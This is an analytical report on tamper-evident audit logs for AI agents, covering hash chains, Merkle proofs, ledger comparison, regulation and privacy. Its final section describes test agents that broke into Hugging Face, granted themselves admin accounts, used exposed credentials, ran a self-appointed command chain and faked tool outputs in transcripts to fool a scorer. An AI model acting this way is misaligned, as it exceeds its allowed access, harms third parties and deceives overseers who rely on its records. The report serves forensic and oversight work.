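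A checkpoint lets an auditor detect a cut-off tail or a rewritten chain. At 10:08 the company could send its auditor *h*₄ and the number of entries, four. If it later removed refund C or altered refund B, it could not produce four entries that ended in the same hash. In the five-plane test, adding such a checkpoint raised detection to 100%. Another party has to hold the checkpoint. *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026) notes that an append-only log under the operator's own control still requires people to trust the operator. If the company sent a checkpoint only once an hour, it could remove refund C without detection at any time before the next one.

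A company could also keep two versions of its log and send each auditor checkpoints from a different one, so that each auditor would find a valid chain. A transparency log makes this harder by publishing one history that everybody can check. The best-known example, Certificate Transparency, records the certificates that identify websites.

Transparency logs arrange hashes in a Merkle tree. If *a*₁ to *a*₄ are the hashes of the four refund entries, the root of the tree is

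*H*(*H*(*a*₁ ‖ *a*₂) ‖ *H*(*a*₃ ‖ *a*₄))

To prove that entry 3 is in the log, the company supplies *a*₄ and *H*(*a*₁ ‖ *a*₂). The auditor hashes entry 3, combines the hash with those two values and checks that the result equals the published root. Each extra layer of the tree doubles the number of entries but adds only one hash to the proof. A proof for one entry in a log of 10,000 therefore needs 14 hashes of 32 bytes each, or 448 bytes, the size Zhang measured. Crosby and Wallach developed such structures for tamper-evident logs in 2009 and, according to Zhang, needed only 3 kilobytes of proof for a log of 80 million events.

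A second kind of proof shows that an earlier version of the log is the beginning of a later one, so an auditor who has kept yesterday's root can check that the company has only added entries since. Two auditors still have to compare the roots they received to find out whether the company gave them different histories. Zhang's system publishes roots but has no mechanism for comparing them, and it does not defend against someone with full control of the computer.

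Operators can delete personal data and keep these protections. In aiAuthZ the chain covers a hash of each entry's sensitive content, so the operator can erase the content without invalidating the chain. An investigator could then still use the log to prove that the company had paid a refund, but could no longer read the customer's bank account number.

### Agent Flight Recorder and the blockchain question

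Bindschaedler and colleagues combined most of these tools in a prototype and measured each layer. Their recorder stores each action as a structured event, with fields for the proposed action, the policy check, the approval, the execution and its effects, among others. It chains the events and puts every 100 into a Merkle tree. Each batch, *t*, produces a value

*R*ₜ = *H*(*M*ₜ ‖ *R*ₜ₋₁)

where *M*ₜ is the root of the tree for that batch. The recorder then publishes the 32 bytes of *R*ₜ on a blockchain, a public ledger that many computers copy and no single party controls. None of the events' content goes there.

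They tampered with an artificial log of 10,000 events at ten positions, including the last two.

| Attack | Plain log | Hash chain | With Merkle trees | With blockchain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Edit an event | 0% | 90% | 100% | 100% |
| Delete an event | 0% | 90% | 100% | 100% |
| Reorder events | 0% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Present a second history | 0% | 0% | 0% | 100% |

The 90% means that the chain failed at one of the ten positions, the final event.

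The full system took a median of 47.6 microseconds to record an event, about 27 more than the 20.3 for plain logging. The paper gives the added delay as about 48 microseconds, but that figure includes the time plain logging takes. The delay rose to around 30 milliseconds when the recorder closed a batch and signed a transaction, which a production system could do in the background. On five real runs of a coding agent, with 38 events in all, the added delay was about 14 microseconds.

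The structured fields made the log easier to search, a benefit that doesn't depend on hashes or blockchains. In one test, a text search of the plain log for policy checks returned 79 matches, only one of them relevant, while a search of the structured fields returned only the relevant one. The researchers planted the failure and wrote the queries themselves, so real investigators might see a smaller benefit.

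The table makes the case for the blockchain look stronger than it is. Detecting a second history requires somebody outside the company to hold the first history's *R*ₜ, but that could also be an auditor, a bank or a timestamping service, which signs a hash together with the time it received the hash. Bindschaedler and colleagues did not test these alternatives, so their experiment shows that an outside witness is useful, but not that a blockchain is better than the alternatives.

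The better argument for a public blockchain is that two companies can both rely on it because neither controls it. Companies whose agents have dealt with each other may end up in a dispute without ever having chosen an auditor or timestamping service that both trust. To use the blockchain, they must still know which account belongs to the recorder, and somebody must have kept the events themselves. An operator can also delay publishing, and nobody will notice unless someone is watching.

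Cost is not a major obstacle. Bindschaedler and colleagues project, from measurements on a test network, that 100,000 events would cost $2.30 on a cheaper network built on top of Ethereum, compared with $6,885 on Ethereum itself. They concede that write-once storage is enough for an internal audit, and that a timestamping service may be simpler for parties that already agree on one. The refund company's dispute is with its own customer over its own payments, so sending checkpoints to its auditor would probably be enough.

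Agent Flight Recorder is explicitly not designed to establish that its record is complete, because it cannot hash an action that bypasses the recorder.

### Why the agent needs a second writer

An agent's harness usually writes the only account of what the agent did. Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) call such a record hearsay, by analogy with the courtroom rule about what a party says of its own conduct. In *Hearsay*, they searched 16 agent frameworks for a record that an outsider could check without trusting the software that ran the agent, and found none. Three frameworks kept an append-only log, but the same software wrote it, and the other thirteen lacked even that. Language models made these judgements from the source code. A second model agreed on 15 of the 16, but no human checked the answers to this particular question.

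Nian and colleagues offer less direct evidence from a scan of six open-source projects. They used Agent Audit, their own tool for finding security flaws in code without running it. Of the 617 findings, 269 were critical, but only 134 were in the tool's highest confidence tier. About 64% concerned tools that accept unchecked input from the model. They argue that a system with such tools cannot produce trustworthy records of its actions. That seems too strong, since a tool could accept a dangerous request and still log it accurately.

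Dai and colleagues tested what a hash chain proves about its writer by adding one to a coding harness and making the harness keep a false record. The harness omitted the model's reply in 14 runs and added a sentence the model had never produced in another 14, and the chain verified in all 28 runs.

They also found a fault that nobody had planted. SWE-agent, a widely used harness, accepts one tool call at a time. When a model sent several together, SWE-agent rejected the reply and recorded neither the reply nor the rejection. It dropped replies for this or a similar reason in 19 of 28 runs with GPT-5.5, and the resulting records did not show that anything was missing.

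Without a second record for comparison, neither models nor people reliably detected alterations through careful reading. Dai and colleagues altered one item in each of 115 records. One model detected 49% of the alterations and wrongly flagged 5% of the unaltered originals. Another detected 85% but wrongly flagged 42% of the originals. Panels of three people detected 37% of the alterations.

The remedy was a separate ledger that the harness could not edit. It logged every message between the harness and the model, every process the harness started and every file it changed. The researchers then compared the ledger with the harness's record in both directions. Anything only in the ledger was an omission, and anything only in the record was an addition or a rewrite. On 84 new runs, with the rules fixed in advance, this exposed 64 of 66 alterations and produced no false alarms. (Vispute and Kadam's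 capture layer for the Agent Execution Record applies the same principle to tool calls.)

In an earlier set of runs, the comparison found 109 of 115 alterations, but it also flagged 37 of the 115 clean records until the researchers added exemptions for text that a harness legitimately writes. They wrote some of those exemptions after reading the records. An attacker model that knew the rules also got past the original check in all 35 attempts where it copied a genuine sentence from elsewhere in the record. A stricter check stopped this, but it flagged two of 21 clean records from one harness.

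The ledger needed to cover actions as well as messages. In another experiment, the harness changed a failed software test to a pass before the model received the result, so the model's messages and the harness's record both contained the same false result. The ledger had separately logged the test program's exit code, which exposed the change in all 11 runs where the test had failed. These experiments all used short coding tasks, so they do not show how well the method would work for agents that pay refunds or answer customers.

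An enforcement point can also act as a second writer. Nian and colleagues reported that Aegis added a median delay of 8.3 milliseconds across 1,000 consecutive tool calls, with 99% under 23.1 milliseconds. Aegis signed and chained its records in the same process. It blocked all 48 attacks the researchers had selected and wrongly flagged 1.2% of 500 harmless calls. The researchers built Aegis themselves. It recorded which agent made a call but not the full chain of delegation behind it.

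### Comparing the agent's log with the payment record

The refund company's payment provider is the obvious second writer. Suppose the provider and the harness both record a reference number for each payment, and on another day an auditor finds the following.

| Provider's record | Agent's log | Possible explanations |
|---|---|---|
| €150, ref. 71 | €150, ref. 71 | The payment happened and the harness logged it |
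| €60, ref. 72 | No entry | The harness omitted it, or another program used `svc-refunds` |
| No entry | €75, ref. 73 | The payment failed, the entry is false, or the provider's record has a gap |

Tracing payments from the agent's log to the provider's record tests whether they occurred, and tracing them from the provider's record to the log tests whether the log is complete. The auditor needs both tests, because checking only the entries in the agent's log would never reveal the €60 payment. Without the reference numbers, the auditor would have to match payments by amount and time, which is unreliable when several customers receive the same refund.

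The auditor should check that each entry exists in both records and that its contents match. If the agent's log listed the card as a payment's destination and the provider's record listed a bank account, the number of payments would match but the records would conflict.

The provider can confirm only the requests that reach it. Its record would not include a refund that the enforcement point blocked, so checking for missing denials requires the enforcement point's own log. The company also has to make sure the agent has no other route to the money. In Dai and colleagues' later tests, the only network connection out of the agent's environment went through the logging software, and no attempt to connect by another route succeeded.

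Signatures, hash chains and even outside checkpoints cannot replace this comparison. If the harness never logs a payment, the company's signed entries and its auditor's checkpoint are the same as if the payment had never happened, so the proof by Zhao and colleagues about unrecorded actions applies here too.

### "Record missing" and "nothing happened"

Even with two writers, some records will be lost. The five-plane paper, published in June 2026, gives a condition for reasoning from what is left. Let *E*′ be the surviving records and Rec(*E*′) the set of actions that an investigator considers possible, given those records. The reconstruction is sound if

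actions that happened ⊆ Rec(*E*′)

The set of actions reconstructed from evidence *E*′, written Rec(*E*′), may include actions that never happened, but it must include every action that did. More evidence should narrow this set or leave it unchanged. If *E*″ contains everything in *E*′ and more, then Rec(*E*″) ⊆ Rec(*E*′).

Suppose the refund company lost entry 3 of its four-entry chain. The numbering shows that one event is missing, and the payment system caps each payment at €5,000. A sound reconstruction therefore allows for a payment of up to that amount. If the provider's complete record shows only one payment for the period, of €900, the investigator can narrow the possibilities to that payment. An investigator who had assumed that nothing happened during the gap would have wrongly ruled it out.

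The paper reports a test on 1,000 synthetic workflows in which the reconstruction never left out an action that had happened. This is reassuring about the software, but a reconstruction that allowed for every conceivable action would also pass. The reported results include no measure of how far the records narrow the possibilities, which is the useful question.

The second result also has a problem. The paper reports that the reconstruction was "monotonic" in every trial because it never shrank as more records became available, but under the paper's own definition it should shrink or stay the same. The test may have tracked the number of confirmed actions, which should grow with more evidence, but then it did not test the condition in the definition.

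To tell a missing record from a quiet period, an investigator needs evidence that the logging system was working. Numbering entries consecutively helps, as does regularly logging that no event has occurred. Nian and colleagues acknowledge that their coverage measure cannot distinguish a stage that never took place from one that nobody recorded, and suggest that systems may need to record when each stage begins and ends.

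Sometimes the surviving records show what a missing one contained. Criado and Such (2015), in *Norm Monitoring under Partial Action Observability*, describe robots that must not enter an occupied office, watched by cameras in only some of the corridors. Their monitor treats anything unobserved as unknown. In one case, a robot is known to have started in office E, and a camera later records it leaving office A. The robot had time for only one move in between, so it must have gone from E to A, which another robot occupied when the move began. The monitor can therefore detect the violation even though no camera recorded it. Likewise, if the refund agent's log contains a retry that refers to an earlier attempt, that attempt happened even if its own entry is missing.

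### When the log is gone

Nian and colleagues also tested how much an auditor can recover from an agent system's final text when no log survives. Their method slightly biases each agent's choice of words according to a secret key. An auditor with the keys can estimate which agent wrote each passage.

In groups of four to six agents, the method attributed 82% to 87% of tokens to the right agent. It recovered the order in which the agents had contributed with similarity scores of 0.91 to 0.95 out of 1. When the researchers removed all agent identifiers, correct attribution fell to between 21.5% and 24.5%, compared with 0% to 4.2% for other methods. Random guessing among four to six agents would be right 17% to 25% of the time, so this result is weak unless the measure requires more than picking the right agent.

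The company would have to set up the method before an incident. It would also have to control how its models choose words, which customers of a hosted model usually can't do. The researchers tested their own method in controlled settings, but not against somebody trying to remove the signal. If the method worked perfectly for the refund company, it might identify the sub-agent that wrote a message about refund B, but it could not recover the destination of the €900, the policy version or Lee's approval.

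## What laws and draft standards require to be recorded

No law is likely to make the refund company keep all the records an investigator would need. The EU AI Act requires logging only for systems it classes as high-risk. Annex III lists high-risk uses, such as screening job applicants or assessing people's creditworthiness, and Annex I covers AI in products that other EU safety laws already regulate. An agent that pays refunds probably falls into neither group.

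### The EU AI Act

Three articles of the Act deal with logs.

- **Article 12** is about design. A high-risk system must be technically able to record events automatically throughout its lifetime. The log must help people identify risks and substantial modifications, and monitor the system in use.
- **Article 19** applies to the provider, the company that develops the system or sells it under its own name. The provider must keep the logs under its control for a period that suits the system's purpose. The minimum is six months, unless another law, in particular data protection law, provides otherwise.
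- **Article 26** gives the deployer, the organisation that uses the system, a similar duty to keep logs. The deployer must also monitor the system and assign its oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

In July 2026, the EU postponed the duties for high-risk AI systems. Zhao and colleagues, citing the amending regulation, report new starting dates of 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III and 2 August 2028 for the products covered by Annex I.

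The words "under its control" could leave a large gap in the records. If a bank uses an agent to assess loan applications, and a hosted service assembles the prompts without passing them to the bank, Article 26 would not oblige the bank to keep them. The company that supplies the underlying model may also fall outside Article 19, because it didn't develop the loan system.

For most systems, Article 12 gives the purposes of the log but doesn't list the fields it must contain. The exception is remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd, where logs must include the start and end of each use, the database searched, the input that produced a match, and the people who verified the result. Article 12 also doesn't specify who should write the log or how to protect it from alteration. Nor does it specify whether a log of payments must include their destinations, though a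 regulator might well decide that a log without them is useless for identifying risks.

Article 14 requires providers to design high-risk systems so that the people overseeing them can understand their limitations, stay aware of automation bias, override their output and stop them. The article does not prescribe a record of any of this. Zhao and colleagues note that a log of confirmations is not evidence that overseers understood the system or were aware of bias. Lee's twelve-second approval of refund B has the same weakness. A dated test of the stop control would at least be evidence that overseers could stop the system.

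### Standards that may fill the gap

An international standard on AI system logging, ISO/IEC 24970, is close to publication. Zhao and colleagues report that since 28 August 2026 it has been at stage 50.20, when the ballot on a final draft normally opens. A European logging standard, prEN 18229-1, was awaiting approval in late September. The European standard could matter more in law, because a company that follows a harmonised standard is presumed to meet the corresponding requirements of the Act once the EU has published the standard's reference. Zhao and colleagues had access to neither text, so their finding that current guidance does not specify which records would settle a given claim doesn't cover either standard.

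Other guidance covers parts of the problem. Zhao and colleagues note that NIST's draft on AI documentation covers datasets and models but leaves whole systems for later, so it has no defined field for an approval step or an execution policy. OWASP, a community that publishes security guidance, asks companies to log the arguments that determine an action's effect, such as the recipient of a message.

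In July 2026, Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026) published the second Singapore Consensus, with more than 100 contributors from 13 countries. Its companion report on agents supports auditability in general terms, as the third of ten principles for managing risk. The others include traceable identity, legibility and human oversight. The Consensus describes itself as scientific and "not a policy document", so it creates no duty to keep a log. It also acknowledges that the evidence behind the ten principles varies considerably.

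### Three drafts for agents

Drafts submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which sets internet standards, give more specific lists of fields. Anyone can submit a draft, and it lapses after six months unless renewed. Words such as "MUST" apply to software that claims to follow the draft, and have no legal force.

The draft with the most standing is by Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues (2026), in *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization*. An IETF working group has adopted it and continues it under the name AIMS. Adoption means that the group has agreed to work on the text, not that it has approved a standard. The July version requires every audit event to record at least:

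- the authenticated identity of the agent
- the user or system it acts for, if there is one
- the resource or tool it is accessing
- the action requested and the authorization decision
- the time and an identifier that links related events
- any security or risk assessment that influenced the decision
- any revocation or other remedial step, and its cause

None of these fields has to include the action's arguments. For refund B, the log could record that the agent asked to issue a refund and that the enforcement point allowed it, without the destination or the €900. The company's original three-line log did include the amounts. AIMS also requires enough monitoring to reconstruct the agent's behaviour, so a company that recorded only the minimum fields could still fail to comply.

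*Agent Audit Trail* (Sharif, 2026) proposes a complete file format with eleven mandatory fields, including the agent's version, the type of action and its outcome. It is an individual submission with no official standing, and was due to lapse on 29 September 2026 unless renewed. The format forbids raw inputs and outputs in the log and stores hashes instead. A company may keep the originals in a separate system, but does not have to.

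Sharif's example shows what this leaves out. A payment agent screens a transfer against a sanctions list, approves it and sends £500. The log records the amount only as an optional "cost estimate" and the recipient only inside a hash. The payment entry gives its authorization as "bearer_token", which is a type of credential and does not identify a grant.

Sharif's draft is an unreliable guide to the AI Act. Its checklist presents four items that apply only to remote biometric identification systems as requirements for high-risk systems in general, and its introduction gives the old starting date of August 2026.

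The other individual submission, *An Architecture for Auditing Agent Delegation and Interactions* (Kühlewind and Birkholz, 2026), is a plan for future standards. It proposes separate records for conversations, actions, delegations and changes in authorization. The agent, the user's software and the outside service each write their own records, and a shared identifier links them. In one example, a user asks for a cheap flight and gets a business-class ticket that can't be cancelled. The user, a booking agency and an airline each had an agent involved, and the records are meant to show which agent caused the mistake.

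The table compares how these documents treat the records that the three refunds required. It includes the examples from Kühlewind and Birkholz, which use placeholder field names.

| Need | EU AI Act | AIMS minimum | Sharif | Kühlewind and Birkholz |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Action arguments | Not specified | No | Hash only | Target and operation only |
| Dependencies | Not specified | Identifier shared by related events | Previous entry; each response linked to its call | Event that prompted the action |
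| Context | Matched input, for remote biometric identification only | No | Optional hash of the input | Prompts and responses, but not necessarily the whole input |
| Authority | Not specified | Agent, person or system it acts for, decision | Trust level and type of credential | Delegation chain, scope and expiry |
| Policy version | Not specified | No | Optional reference to a policy | No |
| Escalation | People who verified a match, for remote biometric identification only | No separate field | Reason and recipient; no entry type for an approval | Approvals and refusals |
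| Revocation | Not specified | Event and cause | No separate event | Old and new state, trigger and person responsible |

None of them requires a link from an action to the data it relied on, so the records they require would not show that refund B's account number came from the attachment. The links they do include connect each entry to the one before it and record only the order of events.

AIMS says a company's policy should be versioned, but the minimum audit fields do not include the version. An investigator of refund A could therefore have a complete archive of policies and still not know which version the enforcement point applied.

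Refund C exposes an ambiguity in AIMS. The draft forbids the use of a cached authorization once a revocation "is received". The company's message receiver had the revocation at 10:07:05, but the enforcement point did not apply it until 10:07:30. Whether the payment at 10:07:20 broke the rule depends on which of these components counts as the recipient. The record that Kühlewind and Birkholz propose would identify Okafor as the person who revoked G1, but their example has only one timestamp, so it would not show the delay. (Sato's draft, with its authority lifecycle events, has the same limitation.)

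Zhao and colleagues suggest two additions that would help with refund B. AIMS could tie each approval to the exact arguments it covers and include those arguments in its minimum fields. Guidance could recommend that companies name a second writer for each type of consequential action and routinely compare the two records.

### Reasons to keep less

These additions would all put more personal data into the log. Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), a company may keep personal data only as long as its purpose requires, and people can in some circumstances demand that the company erase it. The AI Act's six-month minimum for keeping logs does not give companies general permission to keep every prompt.

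Disk space is rarely a good reason to delete records. The 200-call task described earlier needed 119,500 tokens of stored text. At about four bytes per token, a company that ran 1,000 such tasks a day would accumulate roughly 175 gigabytes a year, which fits on an ordinary laptop. A stronger reason to delete records is that the text may contain customers' medical details, bank accounts and complaints.

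Model providers delete prompts on the schedule set in their contracts, often within weeks, and some contracts provide for no storage at all. A company that expects to need an input therefore has to save its own copy when it calls the model.

A complete log is also attractive to thieves. If the refund company had logged the agent's full access token, anyone who read the log at 10:05 might have been able to pay refunds with it. Kasselman and colleagues recommend logging an identifier or hash of the token instead, which is enough to identify the token the agent used. Even a log without content can reveal a lot. Kühlewind and Birkholz warn that the links between events can expose who took part in a task and how an organisation arranges its work, and that attackers already use such data to plan break-ins.

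Replacing data with hashes protects it less than it seems to. A payment card number usually has 16 digits. Someone who knows the six that identify the issuer and calculates the check digit has at most a billion candidates left, and one graphics card can hash them all within seconds. If the rest of the request is predictable, they can recover the card number from the hash.

An investigator can also use this weakness. For refund B, the two obvious destinations are the card on file and the new account. The investigator could construct the payment request with each destination, hash both requests and see which hash matches the log. This works only if the investigator can reproduce the request exactly, including its reference number and format. Adding a secret key to the hash prevents outsiders from guessing, but then the investigator needs the key too.

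### Encrypting individual fields

A company can encrypt the sensitive fields of each entry and leave the rest readable. For refund B, it could encrypt the destination and the attachment and leave the time, the amount and the grant in plain text. Most staff could then use the log without seeing anyone's bank details.

Investigators can no longer run ordinary searches on the encrypted fields. The backward search for refund B depended on finding the account number in one of four documents. With encryption, the investigator would have to decrypt all four first, or thousands if the search covered a whole year. The company could store a keyed hash of each account number as an index, but this finds only exact matches, so it would miss a number with different spacing unless the software had standardised the format before hashing.

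If only the company holds the decryption keys, it can obstruct an investigation by refusing to hand them over. Kühlewind and Birkholz suggest encrypting some data to a specific auditor, which prevents this. But a regulator who gets involved later can't read that data unless the auditor cooperates or the company arranged for a second key.

### Deletion by destroying keys

Encryption also makes deletion easier. If the company encrypts each customer's data with a separate key, destroying that key makes every encrypted copy unreadable, including copies in old backups. The hash chain remains valid as long as its hashes were computed from the encrypted text.

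This is better than the method in Sharif's draft, which replaces a deleted entry with a "tombstone". The replacement no longer matches the hash in the next entry, so checking software has to accept the break if the tombstone contains the original entry's hash. The tombstone has a field for the reason for deletion but none for the person who ordered it. An operator could delete the entry for refund B and falsely record that the customer had asked for erasure, and the chain would still pass the check. The tombstone also sets the outcome to "success", meaning that the deletion succeeded, so if the original entry recorded a denied payment, the denial is lost.

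Destroying a key is irreversible and can erase too much. With one key per customer, the company could not erase the attachment while keeping the payment's destination. A separate key for each field would allow this, but the company would have many more keys to manage. Erasure is also difficult when the harness summarizes a session that involved two customers, because the summary contains data about both. Erasing one customer's data properly means destroying the summary, which someone investigating the other customer's refund may need. Starting a new session for each ticket avoids this problem.

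The customer in refund B may have supplied a fraudulent attachment, and could then ask the company to erase it. The GDPR lets a company refuse erasure when it needs the data for a legal claim, so the company should suspend destroying the keys for the relevant records as soon as it suspects a dispute.

### Different views for different readers

A company can also keep one full log and give each reader only part of it. A support manager might see amounts and approvals, the security team might also see tool calls and policy decisions, and an outside auditor might see everything about the payments under investigation. This limits how many people can read customers' data while preserving all the evidence.

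Withholding fields from a view can also mislead a reader who doesn't know what is missing. If the destination of refund B is absent, the company may have withheld it or never recorded it. An investigator can request a withheld field, but if the field was never recorded, the investigator may never be able to reach a finding. Each view should therefore mark withheld fields and include a keyed hash of their contents. If the company later discloses the destination and the key, the investigator can check that the destination matches the one originally logged. The company should also log who read which records, since access to a full log is a sensitive permission.

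Views are harder to manage when several organisations are involved. Kühlewind and Birkholz suggest that a company could replace its internal delegation chain with an opaque identifier before passing a request to another organisation, or use different identifiers for different services. This prevents outsiders from tracking a customer across services. But in the flight example, the airline's records might contain only an opaque identifier for the earlier agents. To learn whether the user's agent or the booking agency's agent had asked for business class, an investigator would need the table that translates the identifier, and the organisation holding that table might be the one at fault.

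## What investigators could reconstruct from the incidents of 2026

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. As in the flight example, the evidence was split. Hugging Face had records of what happened on its own systems, while OpenAI had the agents' records but did not yet know they were relevant.

The case is a good test of which records an investigation needs, because both companies published detailed accounts and OpenAI let outside researchers read more than a thousand of the agents' transcripts.

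### From disclosure to identification

Hugging Face announced the intrusion on 16 July. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes how the company used more than 17,000 recorded events to rebuild a timeline, list the credentials involved and separate real damage from decoys. The company concluded that an autonomous agent system had carried out the attack, but it did not know which model powered the agents, or even whether that model was hosted or downloadable by anybody. It had reported the intrusion to law enforcement without knowing who was responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*.

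According to OpenAI's technical report, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 17 July, but as a customer asking whether the attack had affected its data. (Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, puts this contact under 16 July, working from a conference talk by OpenAI.)

At 12:03 UTC on 19 July, one of OpenAI's monitoring tools flagged unusual activity involving Artifactory, an internal store of software packages that the agents used. Responders traced the activity to ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can exploit software vulnerabilities, and began stopping the runs about five and a half hours later. They still had no sign of a connection with Hugging Face.

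On 20 July, investigators found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored in an outside account, and contacted Hugging Face. The company had already replaced two of those credentials while responding to the attack. Its own investigation had also identified the same outside account and the network name of OpenAI's Artifactory server. OpenAI announced its agents' involvement on 21 July.

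The identification therefore came from reconciling two independent sets of records, and Hugging Face's record of which credentials it had replaced became part of the evidence. It also involved some luck, because OpenAI states that the activity behind the alert of 19 July played no part in the attack on Hugging Face. Without that alert, the identification could easily have taken several weeks instead of four days.

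OpenAI had earlier chances to intervene. On 27 June a monitoring tool detected suspicious network activity, and responders linked it to ExploitGym agents that were using Artifactory as a message board. On-call staff advised that stopping the run was not required. In early July responders found that someone had gained administrator-level control of Artifactory. They took it offline, revoked the agents' credentials and allowed cyber tests to resume on 7 July. Incident-response leaders did not yet appreciate the message board's significance. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes these as signs that OpenAI missed or failed to act on.

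More logging might not have changed the decision of 27 June, since the responders already knew about the message board. Investigating that decision would require its escalation history, including what the on-call staff saw and who had the right to stop the run. OpenAI's report includes the advice but neither of those details. The company now plans to specify who may pause such activity.

### What the agents' records added

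Hugging Face reconstructed the attack unusually well for a victim because it also had some of the attackers' records. *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) reproduces part of the company's later technical account. Hugging Face recovered logs from an outside sandbox that the agents had taken over and matched them with its own platform logs. This let it reconstruct about 17,600 actions between 9 and 13 July.

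METR, an organisation that evaluates advanced AI models, and Redwood Research, an AI safety research group, examined OpenAI's side. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) found that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another, had exchanged over 70,000 messages and files on the Artifactory message board. About 700 of the agents joined the attack.

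| Finding | Hugging Face's records | OpenAI's records |
|---|---|---|
| Actions | About 17,600, with the credentials and data involved | Each agent's tool requests, though some outputs were false |
| Model | Unknown on 16 July | An internal research model for about 95% of the agents, GPT-5.6 Sol for the rest |
| Number of agents | A swarm, with no count of agents | About 700 in the attack |
| What the agents knew | What they obtained from Hugging Face | Task instructions, other agents' messages and tool results |
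| Motive | An inference from their actions | The agents' stated reasoning |

The transcripts mattered most for establishing motive. Hugging Face inferred in its technical account that the agents wanted to steal the test's solutions. This was reasonable, since the only customer content they accessed was five datasets that seemed to concern ExploitGym or a similar test. But Wijk and colleagues found that the agents had worked out how to generate correct answers about two days before the attack, within hours of setting up the message board. They hesitated to submit those answers because they had read a paper about ExploitGym and believed that a scoring model would check their transcripts for cheating, although OpenAI ran no such check.

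Wijk and colleagues conclude that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked. They used a language model to classify the reasoning of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. By its labels, 97 agents were interested in the scorer and 89 in solutions or other agents' runs. The main motive was understanding the scorer for around 60% and finding solutions or other runs for roughly 30%. The researchers had no time to check these labels carefully, and an agent's stated reasoning can omit real influences. OpenAI still describes the attack as an attempt to find or steal solutions.

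Hugging Face's logs could have looked the same under either motive. The transcripts don't fully establish the motive, but they record the agents' false belief about the scorer, which makes the attack much easier to explain.

### Access with no grant behind it

None of the published reports identifies a grant that authorised the attack, but the agents had many working credentials. OpenAI had given many of its test runs the same Artifactory credential, which creates the same problem as `svc-refunds`. Some agents exploited flaws to gain administrator access, and responders later removed 22 administrator accounts that the agents had created. The system accepted those accounts although nobody with authority had approved them.

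On Hugging Face's side, the agents used real users' credentials that were publicly exposed on the internet. An action taken with one of those credentials would point to that user. OpenAI reports that one agent found 14 credentials on the morning of 10 July, while Wijk and colleagues mention two working ones.

The agents also gave one another orders. One coordinator sent about 10% of all assignments on the message board while it was active, and in a random sample of 30 agents, nine had received work that originated with it. Wijk and colleagues could trace virtually any message to the agent that wrote it, so they could recover much of this chain of delegation, but the coordinator at the start of the chain had appointed itself.

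For most of the period, the agents had no way to check who had posted a message. One agent mistakenly posted under another's name and triggered an unintended action. Some agents then began signing their messages, and by the end of 13 July at least 19 had published keys and the board contained 429 signed messages. A signature could show that two messages came from the holder of the same key, but not that the holder had any right to give orders. In one case an agent seems to have acted on a signed message without verifying it.

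Investigators could reconstruct constraints better. Each agent was instructed to use only a specified vulnerability and warned that it would fail if it used another approach. One agent reasoned, "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra." This establishes that the limit was in both that agent's input and its reasoning. Wijk and colleagues found similar statements in many transcripts, though they searched only 10 to 30 transcripts for them.

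An outsider still cannot reconstruct every limit on a particular agent. OpenAI explains that network restrictions varied between workloads and these tests ran without the classifiers that block risky cyber requests in its products. The report doesn't give the settings for each run, so it cannot replace a capability-state snapshot.

Much of the attack ended around 01:30 on 12 July, when a large share of the agents, including the most important coordinators, stopped at the same moment. Wijk and colleagues think an outside process probably killed them, but do not know which one or why. A record of what triggered the shutdown, and which person or rule was behind it, would have answered both questions.

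### Missing and false entries

Most of the transcripts were missing some of the agent's activity. A container (the isolated environment where an agent's commands ran) could erase recent entries when it reset itself. Some transcripts also ended early.

Wijk and colleagues estimated how much was missing from their transcripts by choosing 100 messages from the board at random and looking for the action that had written each one. They concluded that their transcripts came from agents responsible for well over 95% of the messages and contained a little over 90% of agents' activity on the board. The test, which is the same as tracing payments from a provider's record back to an agent's log, could not detect activity that left no trace on the board. Agents also communicated through other services, but the researchers believe these carried a small minority of the relevant messages.

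The transcripts had approximate start and end times but no times for individual actions. The researchers estimated those times and checked their method against 20 exact times that OpenAI retrieved. The estimates were precise enough for a timeline of several days but would not have been for refund C, where the finding depends on 20 seconds.

Some transcript entries were false because the agents had developed ways to make a transcript show one command while the system ran another, to deceive a scorer they imagined. At least 96 of the roughly 1,300 transcripts contained a faked tool call. One showed a command that should have printed "REAL", but the recorded output was "SPOOFTEST".

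The transcript recorded the same false output that the agent received, so it was accurate about the model's input but wrong about what the computer had done. An investigator would need a record from a second source to learn what ran. Wijk and colleagues found only fakes that were obvious small tests, but they could not rule out subtler ones.

Wijk and colleagues found altered outputs in the transcripts that OpenAI had given them. This is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's report, which states that none of the attempts it observed to manipulate tool records affected the logs that its graders and monitors ultimately see. The two statements may concern different logs or different kinds of tampering, but OpenAI does not explain the discrepancy.

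The copy of the message board may also be inaccurate, because agents had gained administrator access to the underlying system before OpenAI made the copy on 20 July. The researchers think it unlikely that agents altered the messages in any important way, but could not rule it out.

### The terms of the outside investigation

OpenAI and the researchers agreed on seven questions about a period that OpenAI set as 26 June to 13 July. They did not cover how the behaviour arose in training, how well the safeguards worked or how OpenAI responded. Nearly all the transcripts dated from 7 July or later. The researchers saw only one from before 6 July, when OpenAI replaced the Artifactory server and, by its account, erased the earlier messages.

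The three researchers spent six days at OpenAI but could not run the main model involved or retrieve data from OpenAI's systems themselves. Their first set of about 285 transcripts came largely from a search for signs of the intrusion, which would tend to miss agents that had used the board for something else. After they objected that the data was incomplete, OpenAI supplied 1,196 transcripts from a simpler search for any agent that had interacted with the main board.

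OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the published report, and it limited direct quotations of the agents' reasoning to thirty. The researchers state that OpenAI removed nothing else important to their conclusions, except where they say so. They also acknowledge that their wish not to discourage other companies from inviting investigators affected some of their drafting and redaction decisions.

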